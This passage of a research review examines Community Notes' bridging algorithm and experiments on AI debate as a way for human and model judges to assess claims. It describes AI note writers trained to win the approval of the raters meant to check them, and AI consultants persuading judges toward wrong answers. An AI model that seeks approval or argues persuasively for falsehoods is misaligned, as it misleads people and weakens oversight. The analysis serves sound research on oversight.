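Studies disagree on whether AI-written or human-written notes succeed more often. De, Slaughter and colleagues found that 14.1% of AI-written notes earned helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human-written ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and found the reverse, with 13.1% of AI notes and 18.0% of human notes succeeding. Their human figure included only notes on posts their system had chosen. People had usually written first on those posts, because X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51.

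To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. In a separate analysis of individual ratings, AI notes had an advantage of about 10 percentage points among raters near the political centre. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. So AI notes can appeal to more people, but their advantage is smallest among the raters who are hardest to bring together.

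*Collaborative notes*, which X introduced in February 2026, have been less successful. An AI system drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision raised the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. Each revision counts as a new note, so failed drafts may lower this figure. Collaborative notes also had few raters, with a median of 5, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned for the second. Still, 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind, so these notes do reach neglected posts.

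More drafts don't help if nobody rates them, so Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes that have already passed. They took 340 claims that notes on X had corrected and found 140 of them on Bluesky, another social network. Of the 916 matching posts, 48% appeared after a helpful note existed. Their automatic matching was right 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of its matches would have attached a note to the wrong post. Raters also approved each note for its original post, without considering whether it suits the new one.

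### Whether notes written for approval stay informative

A writer who wants approval from both camps can add evidence and remove insults, but can also leave out whatever one camp dislikes. *Supernotes* gives an example with both an addition and an omission. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected, and one existing note said that he lacked the authority and could not keep the promise. The Supernote kept the point about authority, dropped the conclusion that he could not keep the promise, and added that his administration was working to remove medical debt from credit reports.

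Participants in that experiment rated Supernotes higher on coverage and context as well as on tone. Li and Bakker's raters also gave little sign that the AI notes had lost substance. They complained of missing key points about as often for AI notes (38%) as for human ones (39%), and there was no significant difference in how often they called a note incorrect. They credited AI notes with good sources more often (58% vs. 51%), but they also more often called them unnecessary (37% vs. 26%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. This is a mild test of optimization, because Li and Bakker instructed their system to look for sources across the political spectrum and filtered out opinionated drafts, but did not train it on ratings.

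The Community Writer is a harder case because one of its models learned from what raters had previously found helpful. Its choice of posts may matter more than its wording. In the largest stream of candidate posts, the system discards 83% before writing anything. The full stream includes 73% of the posts that have a helpful human note, but the remaining posts include only 56%. Further filters then reject 88% of the drafts, either for poor sourcing or for a low predicted chance of helpful status. An accurate note on a divisive subject can therefore fail, and coverage probably grows fastest where the camps already agree.

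Miller and colleagues reply that AI changes how people and programs write notes, not how X selects them. Human raters still decide under the same rule, and can reject a bland or evasive note. They can also write a better one, and 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. This is a good answer to the worry that AI would control what X displays, but a weaker one on informativeness, because AI writers learned to obtain the same approval that is supposed to check them. As evidence of accuracy, Miller and colleagues cite the *JAMA* study of vaccine notes, but contributors wrote those notes well before X admitted AI writers.

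## Errors in finding the camps, and raters who adapt to the score

The bridging rule can stop one-sided approval only if the factor, the single number that represents a rater's viewpoint, separates the camps correctly. One number may not be enough, because people disagree about more than one thing. Raters may also change how they vote once they learn what the system rewards.

### What the factor measures

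Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the factor with an independent measure of political position. They fitted the standard model to 133 million ratings from before March 2025. They then estimated the politics of people whose posts had attracted notes, based on which members of parliament those people followed.

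In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor of one sign, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had the opposite sign. The factor's sign matches politics less closely for accounts in general. Given one American account whose posts attract notes with a positive factor and one whose posts attract notes with a negative factor, a guess based on their politics about which is which would be right about 82% of the time. Across 13 countries, using each country's main political divide, the average is 81%, with a low of 73% in Israel and a high of 85% in Poland.

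In Japan and Brazil, the factor follows attitudes towards elites and institutions as well as the divide between left and right. The comparison uses the politics of the people who wrote the posts, not of the raters, so it is better evidence of what the notes divide people over than of whether each rater has been placed on the correct side.

When the factor does capture a country's main divide, the rule withholds many of the notes about that divide. Around the 2024 US election, 6.9% of notes about the election reached helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction in Britain, France and Germany.

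### A second line of disagreement

Chuai and colleagues explain that X deliberately kept the factor one-dimensional because the early programme had few contributors, and a model with more dimensions might have fitted chance patterns in their ratings. X expected to add dimensions as the programme grew.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the data now support another dimension. They used 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters, about 1,700 times as many ratings as the 2022 model had. They kept its penalties but gave each rater and each note two factors:

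$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_{u1} f_{n1} + f_{u2} f_{n2}$$

Adding a factor nearly always improves the fit to ratings the model was fitted to, so the researchers hid 2% of the ratings and tried to predict them. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

| Factors per rater and note | Error on hidden ratings | Reduction from adding the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
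| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second factor reduces the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduces it. These figures come from a July 2026 release with 55.7 million usable ratings, because X publishes only its newest data and had replaced the larger June release. The researchers had already compared one and two factors on the June data, where adding the second factor reduced the error by a similar amount, 0.0152.

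They also repeated the fit after randomly shuffling the rating values. The two factors still split the variation evenly, but they no longer helped predict hidden ratings. The improvement in prediction is therefore evidence that the second factor exists, but its large share of the variation in the real data (43%) is not.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first factor as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base this on where each topic lies. Notes about Ukraine and Covid vaccines lie furthest out on the second factor, while notes about immigration, the most politically divisive topic, lie near its middle. The factors can be called the political axis and the trust axis, although nobody measured the raters' politics or trust directly.

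How someone rates notes about scams or guns helps predict how they will rate notes about vaccines, even after allowing for their politics. To test whether the trust axis only reflects a note's subject, the researchers removed all notes about Covid and Ukraine and estimated each rater's political and trust positions from eight other topics. They held those positions fixed, used half the ratings on the removed notes to place the notes, and predicted the other half. The trust position reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for Covid and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine, a larger improvement than the political position gave. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the trust positions among the raters.

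This is good evidence for a second viewpoint, but weaker evidence that the viewpoint is trust in institutions. The axis learned from the eight topics correlates weakly with the trust axis in the full data (0.26), and equally weakly with the political axis. Part of it may reflect raters' leniency or distance from the political centre. Region and language may also contribute, since X's groupings of users by country and language explain 7% of the variation on the trust axis among active raters.

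Raters with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the political axis but spread out continuously on the trust axis, so the trust axis has no obvious camps. Because 1% of raters cast 23% of the ratings, a small group has a large influence on both axes.

The trust axis matters more in some language communities. Greek notes divide raters less than average on the political axis (0.28, compared with 0.39 for all notes) and more on the trust axis (0.46, compared with 0.31). X runs separate models for some groups of users, but none of these models decided the status of any of the 149 published Greek notes.

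### How one factor miscounts agreement

Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the publication rate falls from 71.5% to 11.7% as raters become more divided on the trust axis.

The missing factor doesn't directly cause this difference. When the researchers fitted the same ratings with one factor and then with two, the notes that divided raters over trust had low intercepts both times, so adding a factor would not get them published as long as publication depends on the intercept. But the one-factor model loses the information that raters at one end of the trust axis support these notes. In that model, they appear to be notes with little political slant that people in general like less.

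X could use this information to require agreement across both axes, which would publish fewer notes, or to accept agreement across either axis, which would publish more, including some that only people with the same attitude to institutions find convincing. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open.

Using only one factor can also make a note appear to bridge a divide when it doesn't. Suppose a note falsely claims that a health agency hid a vaccine's side effects. Every rater who distrusts health agencies approves of it, and every rater who trusts them rejects it. Both groups are half left-wing and half right-wing. The single factor represents only politics, so the distrustful raters look like a cross-party coalition.

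The equations from the worked example on scoring give the note's intercept. When the model uses one factor, each rater has a political factor of +1 or −1. When it uses two, each rater also has a trust factor, which is +1 if they distrust health agencies and −1 if they trust them.

| Who rated the false note | Intercept with one factor | Intercept with two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Only raters who distrust health agencies | 0.70 | 0.13 |
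| Three quarters distrust them, one quarter trust them | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Half distrust them, half trust them | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With one factor in the model, the false note reaches the threshold of 0.40 if at least 66% of its raters distrust health agencies. With two factors, the model attributes their approval to this shared distrust, and the note stays below the threshold in all three cases. These raters disagree about many things, but they make the same error about the note because they agree on its subject.

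When both ends of the trust axis supply equal numbers of ratings, the second factor doesn't affect the intercept. This is consistent with the similar intercepts that Andreou and Sirivianos found in real data. The second factor matters when one end supplies most of the ratings, which could easily happen on a post about vaccines because raters choose what to rate. Nobody seems to have counted how often false bridging occurs. X published 11.7% of the heavily rated notes that were most divisive over trust, but the researchers didn't check whether those notes were accurate.

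Organizers can avoid estimating the camps by naming them in advance. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a rule called max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The rule accounts only for divisions that the organizers thought of. In the middle row of the table, for example, the false note would score 75% if the named groups were left and right, but 0% if they were people who trust health agencies and people who don't.

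### Camps of unequal size

Even if all disagreement lay on one line, the model would still have to decide where its middle is. The note intercept is the helpfulness predicted for a rater of average leniency whose factor is zero. But the ratings alone don't determine which raters should be at zero, because for any number $k$

$$i_n + f_u f_n = (i_n + k f_n) + (f_u - k) f_n$$

Subtracting $k$ from every rater's factor and adding $k f_n$ to each note's intercept leaves all predictions unchanged but can change which notes pass.

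Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the model recovers each note's true intercept given enough honest ratings, but the proof assumes that the average rater factor is known. X could set that average to zero if it knew the camps were balanced. When the camps are unequal, the average isn't zero, and X has no independent measure of it.

In practice, the penalties on large numbers determine where the middle falls. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when zero is at the average rater, who is closer to the larger camp. The heavier penalty on intercepts limits how far zero moves towards that camp. If it moves by 0.2, a note that the larger camp favours, with a factor of 0.5, gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That could raise its score from 0.35 to 0.45, enough for it to be published. An equally good note that the smaller camp favours loses 0.1. The earlier comparison of notes rated by camps of 90 and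 10 avoided this problem by fixing the two camps at +1 and −1.

The scoring algorithm's errors also depend on who rates which notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The algorithm made fewer errors when raters preferred to rate notes from the opposing side, because more notes then received ratings from both camps.

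### Raters who learn what the system rewards

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced *Rating Impact*, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a score of at least 5 before they can write notes. This gives raters a reason to predict the outcome instead of reporting their own view. The existing filter, which drops raters who often disagree with the outcome, already gave them one.

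Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that raters had done so. They refitted the model for each week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the factor fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained were also closer to the middle, with their average distance falling from 0.52 to 0.41.

The researchers also followed 1,202 raters who were active both before and after the change. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's factor by the note's factor to measure how well the two viewpoints matched. The correlation between this product and the rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53, so raters' viewpoints predicted their ratings less well after the change.

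If raters vote for the outcome they expect, their agreement is less informative, even though the result may look like progress for a system meant to reduce partisan voting. Take the two opposed judges from the earlier model, who are right 90% of the time when the truth is congenial and 60% when it isn't. Suppose that each independently votes for the outcome they expect half the time, and that both expect the same outcome, which is right 75% of the time regardless of their own judgments. Each judge is still right 75% of the time on average. They now agree in 71% of cases instead of 58%, but the precision of their joint verdicts falls from 93% to 85%, because a wrong expectation can mislead both.

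Conformity also makes it harder to identify the camps. A minority rater who often votes with the majority gets a factor closer to zero, so the model treats that rater's approval as nearly neutral. Here the minority's distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. In the worked example, the same fall raises the intercept of a note rated only by minority raters, all favourably, from 0.32 to 0.40, about the level needed for publication.

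Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the behaviour with a simple formula, in which $r$ is the rater's honest opinion, $m$ the outcome the rater expects and $\rho$ the weight on honesty:

$$\text{reported rating} = \rho\, r + (1-\rho)\, m$$

They assume that $\rho$ is lower for controversial notes, where disagreeing with the outcome is riskier. They prove that when $\rho$ is below 1, the model gets at least one note's intercept wrong, no matter how many ratings it has. If all ratings were honest, the only error would be noise, which more ratings would reduce.

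Raters can also coordinate to exploit the score. *Gaming Consensus* estimates that they could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. Its authors have since deployed mitigations in X's algorithm.

### Other explanations for the shift

The evidence for conformity comes from comparing the periods before and after a date around which much else changed. Twitter made notes visible to all US users in October 2022, the same month Elon Musk bought the company. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Community Notes also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time.

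Because new contributors might have changed the mix of raters, the researchers compared people who had joined before October with people who joined in the following three months. Between the end of 2022 and early 2023, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among the earlier group and stayed close to 50% among the newcomers. But the newcomers aren't an unaffected comparison group, because they faced the same rule from the start. The drop among the earlier group is also smaller with Community Notes' newer code, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

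Following the same 1,202 people doesn't rule out a change in what they rated. If they rated more notes about scams and fewer about elections, viewpoint would predict their votes less well even if nobody had changed their mind. There is some evidence of such a change, because the share of minority raters' votes that went to controversial topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, while their total activity did not fall. The researchers interpret this as minority raters avoiding notes where disagreement is penalized. That would also be a response to the score, but a different one from voting against one's own opinion.

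How topics were classified adds uncertainty. The researchers counted climate as uncontroversial, though Andreou and Sirivianos found it among the most politically divisive topics. The researchers' main classifier and a language model agreed on the topic of only 11% of the notes that both had classified. The results for controversial topics generally point the same way with either method, but they are less reliable than the changes in the factors.

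### Less polarization, or more conformity?

Bertani and colleagues describe a similar shift more favourably. Community Notes replaced vote-counting with the bridging rule in March 2022, and they compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after. The factors of both raters and notes became less clearly divided into two clusters. This also held among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain it.

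The researchers also built a network of who had rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. *Alignment*, which measures how neatly the network splits into two hostile groups, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. *Antagonism*, the share of relationships that are negative, rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Contributors criticized each other more often, but the criticism was less concentrated between the two groups.

These results don't contradict those of Alimohammadi and colleagues, because they concern an earlier change. The data end on September 30, 2022, the day before the other study's cutoff. Both studies find that raters' positions moved closer together. Bertani and colleagues think the bridging rule may have encouraged people to judge notes across party lines, while Alimohammadi and colleagues think a reward for matching the outcome made the minority conform. Both explanations could be true, with the first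 effect followed by the second.

The earlier decline weakens the case for conformity, because part of the change after October may belong to a trend that began in March. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested for a sudden change at the cutoff and found a small drop in how clearly raters formed two clusters, but they had only nine weekly measurements on each side of it.

A rater who has become fairer and one who has learned to guess the outcome both vote less predictably with their camp, so we can't tell them apart from the factors. Checking the accuracy of the notes on which minority raters changed their votes would help, but neither study did this. Bertani and colleagues asked outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, 80 from each period. The later notes scored higher for helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy, and the difference could have been chance ($p$ = 0.155).

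### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an alternative that weights raters by how stable their ratings are. It first fits the usual model and calculates each rater's *residuals*, the differences between their actual ratings and the model's predictions. The average squared residual, $\hat\sigma_u^2$, measures how erratic the rater is after accounting for their leniency and viewpoint. The method then fits the model again, multiplying each squared prediction error by the rater's $1/\hat\sigma_u^2$.

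A rater whose votes typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 has 16 times the weight of one whose votes differ by 0.4. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. It therefore improved typical predictions much more than the worst ones.

Better predictions of ratings don't necessarily mean more accurate notes. A rater who checks the sources and sometimes surprises both camps is harder to predict than one who always votes the party line, and may be given less weight as a result. The researchers also prove that these weights give the most precise estimates of the note intercepts, but only if raters report their honest opinions and the average rater factor is known. The proof doesn't cover the strategic voting that motivated the method.

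The method can also penalize consistent raters when its first stage uses a single factor. If a rater's dissent follows trust in institutions rather than politics, a one-factor model can't predict it well and treats it as noise, so the rater would lose influence. Using two factors should reduce this problem, though Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method with one.

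## How prior beliefs affect the verdicts of debate judges

Two research groups have asked human judges about their beliefs before a debate, whereas Community Notes infers raters' camps from their votes. Both groups also asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, so their data show how often the arguments changed a judge's mind and in which direction.

### Covid-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on Covid-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true or false, and the judge could question them. The debaters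 could cite sources, some of them unreliable, but the judge saw only the arguments. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

In the consultancy sessions, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for the right answer about half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

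| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both camps. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.2). The difference between the camps in debate's advantage over consultancy could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

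Consultancy did badly with mainstream judges because consultants who were wrong often persuaded them. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one switched 60% of the time, and sceptics who had done so switched 39% of the time. People who distrust official advice on Covid-19 may also be slower to trust an AI system, though the study didn't test this.

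The two camps were almost equally accurate before the debates. This could be because their general views had little to do with these claims, or because they made mistakes on different claims. For example, a mainstream judge who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, while a sceptic accepts it. Rahman and colleagues don't report each camp's answers claim by claim, so their results don't show how often a judge's general belief pointed towards the wrong answer. A judge's first answer measures their prior on a particular claim more directly than their general beliefs do.

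The comparison between protocols also has a weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 may have been better at weighing arguments than the full group, and they had already practised in the consultancies. But their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the full group's before the consultancies, so they probably didn't know much more about Covid-19.

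### Unfamiliar questions about science and technology

Carro and colleagues avoided the practice effect by showing each participant only one debate or consultancy. They also chose ten topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten specific questions. Each question had two answers, one fitting the true statement and one fitting the false statement. Participants first chose between the general statements, which determined their camp. They then answered a specific question, read a debate about it and answered again. The researchers kept 507 responses from about 690 people.

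The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each told to argue from the general belief behind its answer. In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the right answer was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights. The opposing debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with others. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11 and 4 points, but neither change was significant. Adding up the published results for all three groups, as the table does, gives a smaller rise, from 48.5% to 58.6%. But 58 judges switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

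| What the judges read | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judging alone | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judging alone | Erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all three groups | Correct | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Debate, all three groups | Erroneous | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

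Judges' general beliefs clearly affected their answers here. Debate narrowed but didn't close the gap between judges with a correct belief, who are congenial to the true answer, and judges with an erroneous belief, who are opposed to it. The opposed judges were still wrong more often than right.

Judges with an erroneous belief gained more because they had more wrong first answers to correct. Across the three groups, they corrected 33% of those answers, compared with 38% among judges with a correct belief. They were also less likely to keep a right answer (73% vs. 88%).

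The same calculation shows how debate differs from consultancy in both studies.

| Study and protocol | Right first answers that judges kept | Wrong first answers that judges corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 84% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% | 41% |

Judges who started with the right answer were much less likely to be talked out of it in debate than in consultancy, presumably because a second debater was there to object. Debate didn't correct more wrong answers than consultancy did. Neither study had a group that answered twice without reading any arguments, so some of the switches in both directions probably came from judges guessing again.

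Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

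Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After reading about the 1970s ban, for example, a participant might be asked whether the crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among judges with an erroneous belief and fell from 73% to 71% among the others. Overall accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as after a debate on the question itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance, so the evidence is weak.

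The study also shows only how people who wrongly doubt a scientific achievement respond to a debate, not how people who wrongly believe in one would. In all ten topics, the true general statement was that scientists had achieved something or were making progress, and the false one was usually that they had not. A judge who knew nothing about the topics but tended to believe reports of technical progress would have been right every time. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

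### Panels of human judges

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Most members held a correct general belief in half the groups and an erroneous one in the other half. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy of any protocol with human judges.

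Most of that increase comes from the debate, since individual judges were already right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. Confidence weighting got only two more groups right, out of 72, than a simple majority did. The result still depended on which camp had the majority. With confidence weighting, groups with a correct majority were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, while groups with an incorrect majority were right 44.4% of the time.

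Discussing a debate didn't clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in online chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Seven of them switched from the right answer to the wrong one and six switched the other way, so accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

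The confidence filter raised the human judges' overall accuracy, but the researchers don't report how it affected each camp. After the debate, the camps' average confidence differed by less than 4 points. Judges with an erroneous belief were more confident on average than the other camp in the single-judge experiment but less confident in the voting groups, so a confidence filter wouldn't obviously remove them.

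### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers assigned them beliefs in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model judged the debates once with the correct general belief and once with the wrong one. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debate.

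| Judge | Correct belief assigned | Erroneous belief assigned | No belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 91.8% → 91.3% |

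Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the belief they already held. Claude's changes were small and not significant in this experiment, but they went in the same direction in all seven panel experiments. They were larger when Claude had to answer a related question after the debate, with accuracy rising from 88.9% to 96.5% when its belief was correct and falling from 14.6% to 5.6% when it was wrong. A two-sided debate gives a judge arguments for either answer, so a judge who accepts the arguments that fit their belief and dismisses the rest will end up more convinced. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, like the human judges, instead became more accurate whether their belief was correct or wrong.

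Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was correct and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was wrong. With nobody arguing the other side, Claude often deferred to the consultant, who was right half the time.

Three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, made a different kind of error by favouring whichever argument they read first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Judges with correct and erroneous beliefs shared this error, which can be detected by presenting each debate in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

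Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when a judge had an erroneous belief. In the panel experiments, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief. Among judges with a correct belief, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only 10% to 37% among judges with an erroneous belief. Keeping only the confident verdicts would therefore preserve the errors that matched these judges' erroneous beliefs and discard many of the verdicts that the debate had corrected.

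### Panels of model judges

Most of the model panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, split 2–1 or 4–3 between opposing beliefs. After the debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when the majority had started with the correct belief and 12.1% of the time when it had started with the wrong one.

Weighting votes by confidence had a larger effect in panels of seven. It raised accuracy from 20.7% to 42.9% in panels where most judges held a false belief, but lowered it from 91.9% to 81.3% in panels where most held a correct one. Averaged over the two kinds of panel, accuracy was 62.1% with weighting and 56.3% without. Weighting let the minority win more often, whether or not it was right. Average accuracy may have risen because judges with a correct belief were slightly more confident.

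In other panels, the judges exchanged arguments over three rounds and then answered again, and they tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the instructions required consensus, 53.8% of minority judges gave in. Panels that had to agree were right 44.0% of the time, down from 49.0% for the majority view before discussion. The loss came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

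Judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In panels of three copies, minority judges with a correct belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with a wrong belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, or that judges commit more strongly to wrong beliefs.

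Diverse panels did better than uniform ones. They combined five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge had a demographic profile as well as a belief. In panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and lowered that of the uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority on diverse panels were also more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it.

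The erroneous belief seems to have influenced judges less in the diverse panels. The published averages imply that, before the debate, judges with an erroneous belief were right about 33% of the time in diverse panels of seven, compared with 10% in uniform ones. When more judges start out right, the majority is right more often, so conforming to it would be enough to improve the result. The researchers also changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they can't separate the two effects.

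Neither research group tested a bridging rule. Carro and colleagues knew which camp each judge belonged to, but used this only to compose the panels and analyse the results. They didn't test voting with diverse model panels, so their study can't tell us whether mixing models would help if the judges voted separately. Their consensus panels required agreement, but agreement is weaker evidence when judges reach it by giving in to a majority. A concurrence rule would take their votes before any discussion.

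The experiment that mixed people and models comes close to providing such votes. Each room had one model judge with a correct belief and one with an incorrect belief. After reading the debate, the first was right 98.8% of the time and the second 32.6%. They gave the same answer in 33.7% of rooms, so a rule requiring them to agree would have left about two thirds of the questions undecided.

### Assigned and held beliefs

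These results help predict how people would judge only if a belief assigned in a prompt works like one a person actually holds, and the prompts give reason to doubt that it does. Carro and colleagues told each model to respond "authentically" from its assigned belief, to take that belief into account and not to rely on its general knowledge. They also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may therefore be following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the mixed results may partly reflect how models handle these conflicting demands.

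Debate helped people with mistaken beliefs but not Claude Sonnet 4 when it was assigned such beliefs, perhaps because Claude already knew most of the relevant facts. A person with a mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft usually lacks the facts, and a debate can supply them. Claude was right 85% of the time with no assigned belief, so the debate mainly repeated facts it had been prompted to set aside.

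Assigned beliefs were also stronger than people's own. Before the debate, Claude's accuracy differed by 78 points between the two assigned beliefs, while the human camps differed by 37. Across the experiments, models answered in line with their general belief 87% of the time, and people did so 67% of the time. People's confidence rose after a debate, but confidence fell in all five commercial models with an assigned belief, including those that had become more accurate. Qwen, one of the small open models, instead became more confident when the prompt gave it a mistaken belief.

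To make their model judges more lifelike, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and Covid-19 beliefs of an actual participant and had it judge the same claims. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after a debate if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time without a persona.

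The researchers see this as a promising sign for AI oversight, but the personas may not have caused the rise in accuracy. The persona prompt also told the judge to challenge claims without proper citations and specified which evidence counted as verified. The plain prompt had no such rule. It would be odd if prior beliefs, half of them sceptical, made a judge better at finding the truth.

The personas didn't make the model's verdicts after a debate more like the participants' either. The model agreed with the matching participant 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Given their accuracies, the two would agree about 61% of the time with a persona and 58% without one if their errors were unrelated, so the persona, if anything, made the model's mistakes less like the participant's. After a consultancy, however, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

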